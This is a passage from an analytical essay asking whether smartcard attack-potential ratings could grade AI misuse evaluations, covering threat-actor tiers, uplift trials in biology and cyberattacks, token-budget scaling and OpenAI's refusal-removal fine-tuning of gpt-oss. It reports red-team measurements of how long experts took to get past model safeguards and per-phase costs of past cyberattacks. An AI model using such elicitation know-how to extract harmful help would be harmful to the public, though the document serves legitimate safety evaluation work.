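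The experts agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical attacks, espionage and supply chains, and more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied especially on side-channel attacks, which exploit physical traces such as power consumption or radio emissions. Smartcard laboratories routinely rate these attacks. The comparison is imperfect because a company's servers are harder to get close to than a card in the attacker's hand, but it suggests that much of the agreement among smartcard evaluators comes from practice with the same attacks.

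### Using the categories for a different target

The 2026 report applied the same five categories to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the actors the same but changed the list of attacks. It has 44 types, six of them new, because a thief can steal an idea in ways that wouldn't work for terabytes of parameters, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting a researcher to talk.

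Twenty experts took part, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale and calculated "gap scores", which compare the attackers' capability with the strength of the defence. Some attacks looked feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. These attacks need little skill because they succeed mainly when the defender has made a mistake.

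It was convenient to have a description of actors that did not depend on any particular attack, but both reports are about theft, and someone who wants harmful help from a publicly sold model does not have to steal it. Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, states that the actors likely to gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to match an OC3 group's ability to steal a model. Ranking actors by their ability to steal a model may therefore be a poor way to rank them as potential misusers.

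Stolen goods also differ in how easy they are to use. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A score for AI elicitation could have the same problem. A low score would mean that an actor can easily get the model to perform, but the actor might still be unable to use the result.

### Actor tiers in a safety case

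*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) used actor tiers to assess misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The paper's safety case is an inability argument, meant to show that a model could not help much with cyberattacks even without safeguards.

The ranking covers seven actors, five of which appear below. The other two are a cybersecurity expert, just above the practitioner, and a well-resourced nation state, at the top.

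| Actor | Skill | Budget | Time | Stated equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | OC1 |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical expertise, little or no knowledge of security | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | None |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | None |
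| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 | Not given | None |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Many people with expertise across the whole field | Up to $1–10 million | Several months | OC4 |

The four lowest tiers all have the same budget, so they differ almost entirely in skill. This makes the steps between them easier to interpret than those between RAND's categories, where people, time and money all increase together. But an amateur with $50,000 has no obvious place in the ranking.

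The equivalents are also rather loose. RAND's OC1 is at most someone with limited professional expertise who spends several days, while the novice here has no expertise and several weeks. An evaluator who treated "OC1" as a precise term could test for either attacker.

Goemans and colleagues say a model provides uplift if it lets an actor operate as effectively as one from a higher tier. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer would support this claim with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

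To interpret the results, evaluators need to know how each type of actor would do without the model. If apprentices typically solve a certain share of the exercises, that share can serve as the tier's threshold. Ideally, evaluators would measure it in experiments with real people, although volunteers may lack a criminal's motivation and constraints. Using test scores to define tiers in practice is a second way of linking actors to tasks, and it relies more on measurement than RAND's panel of experts did.

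A definition based on whole tiers hides any improvement smaller than a tier. A model that made every apprentice twice as fast without moving any of them up a tier might not count as providing uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by calling for a more nuanced framework that also covers larger-scale or more frequent attacks.

They also hold that whether elicitation is adequate depends on the actor. They define ordinary under-elicitation as less effort than the threat actor could foreseeably manage. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated actor, while a more sophisticated one calls for better tools and further training of the model. Even that may not be enough for states, which may have private collections of software weaknesses to train a model on.

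### The EU's elicitation requirement

European guidance now includes the same principle. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks, and its Appendix 3.2 calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario they are assessing.

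Appendix 3.2 has no scale for rating actors. The relevant actors depend on the developer's risk scenario, so a developer that assumes a weak attacker has an easier minimum to meet. The separate requirement to use state-of-the-art methods limits how much easier. Matching a strong attacker is much harder. The European Commission gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, whereas an OC4 operation has a year.

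*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, and they may have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They may not be able to match a state, and they can't easily tell how far short they fall because information about what states can do is classified.

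Smartcard laboratories are also short of time, so they estimate the parts of an attack they don't finish. According to Zhang, Microsoft's safety policy similarly calls for extrapolating from the resources spent on elicitation to those that actors have. Such estimates are probably harder to make for a model than for a card, because an evaluator who has recovered half of a key knows what is missing, but one who has spent a month on a model may have no idea what a second month would reveal.

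In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, reviewed what eight developers had reported about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of them reported a range of techniques:

- Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text the model could process, improved prompts based on earlier failures, and tests of versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.
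- OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge. It also used custom training and better prompts "where relevant", but did not specify in which tests.
- Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, along with tools and software that let the model plan and check its work.

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done the work without reporting it, and all eight have had a year since then to change their practice.

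The three fuller entries list techniques, but none identifies the actor the developer was trying to match, so a reader can't tell whether 12 attempts is too many for a novice or too few for a state. Zhang raises the same problem by asking whether 5 or 100 attempts would better reflect a given actor's time and money.

### Actors in company policies

Zhang also collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. Some are fairly specific. Amazon's "moderately skilled actor" has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's expert has a PhD-level education. Other policies contain labels such as "well-resourced" without a figure. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks.

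Two companies come close to describing the effort behind an attack. In 2024, the coding company Magic described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. That description includes expertise, time and budget for one outcome. Meta's policy of April 2026 refers to discoveries that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average. Neither company converted its description into points, but both descriptions contain the kind of information a smartcard evaluator would ask for.

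The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. In the second case, there is no human attacker whose skill can be rated.

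The report lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Only Amazon's and Microsoft's specify how skilled the human attacker is. Meta's and OpenAI's mostly concern what the system can do to a type of target, such as a corporate network with up-to-date protection. In cybersecurity, companies already describe attacks at least as readily as actors, but they seldom specify how much effort those attacks would take.

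The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges several gaps. Companies have not agreed on what "significant" uplift means, so each has to use its own judgement. Their frameworks generally leave out highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do the most damage. It is also unclear how to compare a model that helps thousands of novices a little with one that helps a single group a lot.

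Leaving out strong actors is becoming harder to defend. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

### The case for tiers

Tiers are easy to connect with evidence about real attackers, because police and intelligence records contain figures for what attackers spent, while nobody records attackers' point scores. Zhang based the money tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

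Policymakers can also act on tiers directly. RAND matched each of its five categories with a security level, so a company that wants protection from crime syndicates can look up the measures for level 3. Shared tiers would also let readers compare tests from different developers. Zhang cites research on six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance. Correlations between their ratings were as low as 0.38, partly because the agencies rated different things.

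But the evidence behind the tiers is uneven. For time, Zhang combined records of how long terrorists spent planning with records of how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. These are different phases of an operation, and Zhang treats them only as rough proxies. Data on expensive operations is also scarce, so the tiers are least reliable for the most dangerous actors.

I find the problem of uneven actors more serious. A single ranking works well if people with more money also have more skill, more time and better access, but insiders and lone scientists don't fit that pattern. Zhang's six separate grades solve this, but they remove the simple order that made tiers attractive to policymakers. Five of the attributes have five tiers and the other has four, which makes 12,500 possible profiles, and Zhang gives no rule for deciding which of two mixed profiles is more dangerous.

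### The case for scores

The evaluator scores an attack that somebody has carried out, at least in part, and so needs to know what the attack required, not what a foreign intelligence agency can do. Breaking the score down by factor also shows which factor made the attack difficult. If a new tool cuts the time from a month to a day, the score changes, even if the tier of actor that can carry out the attack stays the same.

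The main difficulty for AI is that developers often want to show that a model can't do something, and when every attempt fails, evaluators have no successful one to score. Smartcard laboratories face this too, but they can work from a catalogue of known attacks and from partial successes, while AI evaluators have less to work from. Zhang reports that the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

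A score can also mislead when the attacker has already done most of the work, as in RAND's browser example. It also measures the effort one attack takes, but not how many people could make that effort. If a million people have the necessary skills, a moderately difficult route may be more worrying than an easy one that needs a rare machine.

I think scores and tiers measure different things, and the first premise holds only if someone links them. A score could describe what it took to elicit a particular capability from a particular model. Deciding who would do it requires separate information about actors and a comparison made factor by factor. Neither RAND nor Goemans and colleagues used a points total to make the link. RAND used expert judgement, and Goemans and colleagues proposed using test results.

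### Whether anyone has proposed the adaptation

A limited search found no published proposal to use attack potential for AI capability evaluations, but researchers have published several related grading methods.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the security company Irregular, describes how to convert raw test results into capability levels that correspond to levels of risk. It calls for tests with a well-defined difficulty, but it grades the model's capability rather than the difficulty of the tests.

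*Graph of Effort* (2025) is closer to the smartcard method because it scores the effort needed to use AI in an attack on a known software weakness. The analyst adds up scores for three criteria at each step of the attack and combines the steps. The method assumes an adversary with unlimited resources, full knowledge of the weakness and the skill to train AI systems. This avoids underestimating the attacker, but it also removes the differences between actors that an AI version of attack potential would need to capture.

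*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes a "cost differential score" to measure how much a model reduces the cost of representative cyberattacks. A high score is a bad result, unlike in smartcard certification. The score also measures the reduction in cost, whereas a smartcard rating measures how difficult the attack is. A model that cuts the cost of an attack from $10 million to $1 million saves far more than one that cuts it from $2,000 to $200, but an amateur could afford only the second attack.

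## Expertise and time

The second premise of the case for adaptation is that evaluators can grade expertise and time. Smartcard laboratories have graded both for more than twenty years, and their definitions are now quite detailed. Those definitions are hard to apply to AI because a language model may contribute a lot of skill to an attack, whereas a smartcard contributes none to an attack on itself.

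### How smartcard evaluators define expertise

ENISA sorts attackers by what they can do in at least one field, such as cryptography, software attacks, reverse engineering or hardware manipulation. An attacker can count as proficient or expert based on skill with either attacks or tools.

| Level | Skill with attacks | Skill with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | None in particular | None in particular |
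| Proficient | Follows available procedures and adjusts settings that the instructions describe in detail; has basic knowledge of the technology | Operates off-the-shelf equipment with the help of its manual |
| Expert | Devises attacks, builds newly published ones, or adapts complex ones to a new target; has deep knowledge or long experience | Operates complex equipment that takes more than a manual to learn, such as a focused ion beam station |
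| Multiple expert | Expert skill in two or more strictly different fields | No separate definition |

Given a published paper about an attack on a chip, an expert could build the attack and change it to get around a countermeasure that the paper did not cover. A proficient attacker would first need someone to write out the procedure, including which settings to change and how.

Laboratories have some freedom in borderline cases. They can rate a fully documented procedure as expert work if it is very hard to carry out, as some physical manipulation of chips is. They can also rate an undocumented procedure as proficient work if it is simple and barely differs from a documented one. So written instructions, which are much of what an AI model gives its users, don't always turn expert work into proficient work.

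### Why the time is the attacker's

The time in a rating is an estimate of how long an outside attacker would take, rather than the time the laboratory took. The laboratory may stop sooner than a patient attacker would, or work faster because of earlier evaluations. ENISA gives no general rule for counting that earlier work.

A laboratory can estimate the time for an attack it has not completed, but only if its results show how the time grows. For example, suppose it recovers one byte of a 16-byte key in ten days and can show that every other byte needs its own ten days of measurements. The whole key would then take 160 days, which justifies a claim of more than four months. If the laboratory had found the first byte by a lucky guess, it could not make this estimate, because the guess would not show how long the other bytes would take.

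An estimate of attack time means little unless it specifies the attacker's expertise. Work that takes an expert a month may take a proficient attacker a year, or may be beyond that attacker's ability. Smartcard evaluators assign separate points for time and expertise, but they have to choose both values for the same attacker.

### Skill with the model and skill with the task

Someone who misuses an AI model may need two kinds of skill. The first is skill at elicitation, which includes asking good questions, giving the model suitable tools and noticing when an answer is wrong. The second is skill in the harmful task itself, such as laboratory technique or knowledge of computer networks. The Tsinghua taxonomy of misusers grades the two separately. A person can have one without the other; for example, a programmer who works with AI agents every day may have no laboratory experience.

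In a smartcard rating, the expertise an attack requires is fixed. In an AI misuse evaluation, the required expertise depends on the model. If a task takes a trained virologist without the model but only an undergraduate with it, the difference in expertise between those two people is the model's uplift, which the evaluation is supposed to measure. Evaluators therefore have to determine the required expertise by testing, and test again when a better model appears, rather than enter it in a table in advance.

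### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models could replace practical laboratory skill. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

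Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers described the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

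Four of the 77 participants with models managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant. Other results were more favourable to the models:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was significant only among people who attended nearly every session, where the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%.
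- The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.
- The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Too few people finished for the trial to narrow this range. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

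Records of model use are more informative about expertise. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before the researchers assigned the groups. Use then varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Previous experience with models or biology also made no detectable difference to how much the models helped, although the participants were all novices, so their biology experience varied little.

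In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models scored well on tests but helped only modestly in the laboratory. Novices may know too little biology to recognise a bad answer or think of the next question, or they may have been too unskilled with the models to get the best answers from them. The first would be a lack of skill in the task and the second a lack of skill at elicitation. The trial can't show how much each contributed.

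Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some of what the novices lacked was probably easier to learn by watching someone's hands than by reading. This resembles ENISA's borderline case, in which a procedure is fully written out but still takes an expert to perform.

### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gained more from access to models when the work involved no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is somewhat lower.

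On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 28%, while experts with only the internet scored 22%. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25%, the experts 33%, and models working alone 49%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants often failed to get the best available help from the models.

They also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Advice to defer would have helped on the molecular biology test but hurt in Hong's DNA task, where the models were often wrong. Users need some knowledge of the subject or of the model's weaknesses to judge when to trust an answer, so subject expertise and skill in using the model overlap here.

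*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, someone who starts with more expertise may also get more expertise from the model.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found large gains in planning. Non-experts who used models to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who used only the internet. In the institute's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such relationship. The institute's result might partly reflect that people who get further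 have more to ask about.

These studies are hard to combine into one grade of expertise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials with between eight and 153 participants, some of which report pass rates and others ratios of scores. The meaning of "novice" also varies. Half of the participants in Hong's trial came from biological fields, though they had little laboratory experience, while some of Zhang and Knight's novices had experience prompting and testing models. Smartcard laboratories would not get comparable ratings if each defined "proficient" differently.

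The newest of these trials, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), is small and inconclusive. Novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or the existing model Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Beam's users scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the trial compared two models, it also can't show how much either one adds to an internet search.

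### Cyberattacks with chatbots and with agents

In cybersecurity, the least skilled people may gain the most from AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for RAND and commissioned by the AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants at different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks, half with AI models and half without.

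On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Models helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

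A smartcard evaluator would find it awkward to rate a model that makes the first steps of an attack easy when a later step still needs an expert. The most demanding step normally sets the expertise level, so the rating would not change, even though many more people might now get started.

The later steps soon became easier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI agents with human performance on offensive cyber tasks. It found that the AI available in April 2026 made these capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Participants in the earlier trial had to understand a model's advice and act on it, whereas an agent can carry out many of the steps itself. A January estimate of the skill the attacks required would have been badly out of date by spring.

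### From evaluators' hours to an estimate of risk

The AI Security Institute has helped develop a way to take attackers' time into account without using points. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model has dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse. The developer argues that the safeguards make misuse slow and difficult enough to keep the risk acceptable, whereas Goemans and colleagues' safety case relied on the model being unable to help much.

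The argument has three main steps:

1. Evaluators pose as attackers and measure how much effort it takes to get harmful help past the safeguards. They can test the safeguards separately and then combine the results.
2. The developer enters the results in an "uplift model", a calculation that also uses evidence about the AI's capabilities and about likely attackers. The calculation estimates how far the extra effort would discourage real misuse and how much risk would remain.
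3. The developer compares that risk with a limit set in advance and keeps measuring after release. If the risk rises too far, the developer improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

The third step works only if the developer can react in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) allows one month for this, but describes the figure as an arbitrary placeholder for the developer's own estimate.

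The end result of a smartcard rating is the effort an attack requires, but the uplift model uses that effort as an input and has to include an assumption about whom it would deter. For example, ten hours of work might deter most casual users but hardly any determined ones. The assumption may well be wrong, but writing it down lets others challenge it.

Some measurements of this effort are public. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The two tests covered different kinds of misuse, so the shorter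 time does not mean that safeguards had weakened since December.

All of these hours are for specialists. The institute expects a novice to take far longer but gives no figure, so readers have to guess. Smartcard laboratories face the same gap between themselves and outsiders, but they have definitions of the outsider and a certification body to settle disputes. Their time scale, however, is rather coarse for this purpose, with only two steps below a day.

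The figures measure one part of elicitation, getting a model to comply. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may not understand it.

### What each phase of a cyberattack costs

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* treats time differently, by holding expertise constant. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. Each expert studied two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses for every phase, giving ranges and a confidence level. A second expert then reviewed or commented on the figures.

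The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization: preparing the malicious tool | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
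| Delivery: getting the tool to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation: using a weakness to break in | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation: establishing a lasting presence | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control: directing the tool remotely | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives: for example, stealing data | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

At that salary, the average cost of preparing the tool would pay for about five months of one expert's time. The last row depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. Without it, the average cost of the final phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

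These estimates give evaluators a baseline for judging where AI help would matter. A model that did all the installation work would cut the attacker's total time by about 3% on average, while one that halved the work of preparing the tool would cut it by about 18%. Because the hypothetical attacker is always the same, a change in days can be attributed to the AI and not to a difference in skill. But the table doesn't cover less skilled criminal groups, which might find a different phase hardest.

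The framework also suggests estimating how much knowledge a user still needs when an AI model is helping by looking at how complex the prompts have to be. This is close to a rating of expertise, but it mixes skill at handling models with skill at breaking into networks, since a long, precise prompt may reflect either one. DeepMind's results for the model it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, are mostly success rates on practice challenges, of which the model solved 11 out of 50. They don't show how many days a real attacker would save.

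### Rating elicitation alone

A supporter of the smartcard method could answer these problems by narrowing the rating. The score for a smartcard attack covers extracting the key, not what the thief does with it afterwards. Similarly, a rating for AI could cover only the skill needed to get a harmful answer or action out of the model, and threat modelling would cover the laboratory work or the rest of the attack. Even if the model knew a great deal about virology, that knowledge would no longer change the meaning of the expertise grade.

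There is good evidence that skill at elicitation has an effect of its own. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model and raised its success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by almost ten percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as a basic version to reach a 25% success rate. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the gains came from elicitation. However, the changes included instructions about known attack patterns, so the elicitation also drew on some knowledge of cybersecurity.

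Whether elicitation can be rated separately from subject knowledge probably depends on how easily the user can check the result. Someone who extracts an AES key can test it by decrypting a message, and someone who attacks a practice system either finds the hidden text or doesn't. In these cases, an evaluator can rate the elicitation without considering what else the user understands. A laboratory protocol can't be checked this way until somebody tries it, and a novice may not be able to tell a good one from a bad one. So in biology, an evaluator rating elicitation alone would have to either ignore whether the answer was correct or count the subject knowledge that the rating was meant to leave out.

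None of these trials varied subject knowledge and elicitation skill independently. Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same training in using models, and Aguirre and colleagues compared people by technical skill. A trial could separate the two by recruiting people with and without subject knowledge, then giving a random half of each group thorough training in elicitation.

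## Compute and equipment

People can often get more from an AI model by paying for more computation, either to let it work on a problem for longer or to train it further. The third premise of the case for adaptation is that evaluators could grade this computation the way smartcard laboratories grade equipment, with levels that separate actors who can afford a result from those who cannot.

### How smartcard evaluators class equipment

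ENISA classes equipment by price and availability, with the purchase price as the main guide.

| Class | Purchase price | Availability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | From a nearby shop or the internet | Personal computer, low-end oscilloscope, high-end graphics card |
| Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 | Obtainable with more effort | High-end oscilloscope, high-end laser workstation |
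| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | Specially made, restricted or very expensive | High-end electron microscope, chip reverse engineering workstation |

Equipment is rated by the purchase price of one machine, new or refurbished, not by the cost of the attack. An attacker who uses a €300,000 microscope for one afternoon is therefore in the same equipment class as one who uses it for months. The difference in duration affects only the elapsed-time rating.

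ENISA lets evaluators reconsider a bespoke rating if attackers could rent the machine, depending on what they would have to do with it. It sets no rental price at which the rating drops. Few people can operate these machines well, so an attacker may also have to hire an operator. Evaluators should therefore check that their equipment and expertise ratings are consistent.

The scheme already covers computing power, because ENISA counts cloud and online services as equipment. One high-end graphics card is standard, while "hundreds of PCs linked across the Internet" are specialised, even though each PC alone would be standard. Quantity can therefore raise the class, but there is no rule for how many machines it takes. This probably matters little for smartcards, since most of the expensive items on ENISA's list are instruments for examining or disturbing a chip. For AI models, however, the amount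 of computation is the main thing to grade.

### Running a model longer and training it further

Run-time computation is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually measure it in tokens. A larger token budget lets the model reason for longer, use tools and correct its mistakes, or make several attempts. Anyone with an account can buy more tokens, up to the provider's limits.

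Further training changes the model's parameters, for example to make it better at one subject or to stop it refusing requests. The actor needs an open-weight model or a provider that offers training as a service. Most of the cost comes at the start, and afterwards anyone with a copy of the trained model pays only to run it.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists access to computation, skill at elicitation and knowledge of the subject among the ways in which malicious actors differ. These resources can partly replace one another. AISI cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar techniques improved a model about as much as increasing its training computation 5 to 20 times would have. AISI's own cybersecurity agent also needed far fewer tokens once researchers had tuned it. An estimate of the computation an attack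 needs therefore has to specify the user's skill, as a smartcard evaluator's time estimate does.

### What longer runs achieve

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Older models usually stopped improving early in a long run, but models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

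With a limit of 50 million tokens, these runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. An amateur in RAND's lowest category, with a budget of $1,000, could pay for about 100 runs at the average price, but would also need software as good as AISI's. Evaluators spend much more because they have to repeat many tasks many times, while an attacker may need only one success.

The benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. For five of these, they compared results at a typical published budget with results at a larger one. Where published budgets varied, the table uses the highest.

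| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

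The gains in the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within a budget of 16,000 tokens. On the institute's cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The two largest averages in the table hide big differences between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems.

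Feedback explains some of the gain. In half of the runs on the five tests, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, the model got credit if any of its answers was right. An attacker who breaks into a computer will know that the attack worked, but a novice with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which one to use. Extra computation probably helps the novice less than these scores suggest.

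AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses the gain from a larger token budget in human working time. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes with 80% probability. For the best models on narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. This 20-fold increase in budget matches the ratio between the top and bottom of ENISA's specialised class, but at the March prices it costs tens of dollars at most, far below the €10,000 at which that class begins.

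AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that would take a person an hour, and billions on work that would take a week. At the highest price from March, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and a few billion would cost less than many items of specialised equipment. The token counts come from cybersecurity and software engineering, and they vary a lot between tasks of the same length.

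Newer models generally gain more capability from a large token budget than older ones do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability over a range of budgets, because results at large budgets help estimate what well-resourced actors could do, and results at small budgets what people with little money could do. A developer that has to match misuse actors' elicitation, as the EU's Code of Practice asks, could then look up the capability measured at the budget it expects those actors to have.

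Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This comes closer to the cost of an attack than a purchase price does. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls as the budget per attempt rises, because more attempts succeed, and later rises as attempts with no chance of success use up tokens. An evaluator who tested only a very small budget could therefore overestimate the cost of an attack.

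### OpenAI's test of further training

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, and trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. They assumed an adversary with:

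- technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and good training infrastructure
- the ability to collect specialised training data
- a large computing budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars for time on graphics processors
- too little expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch.

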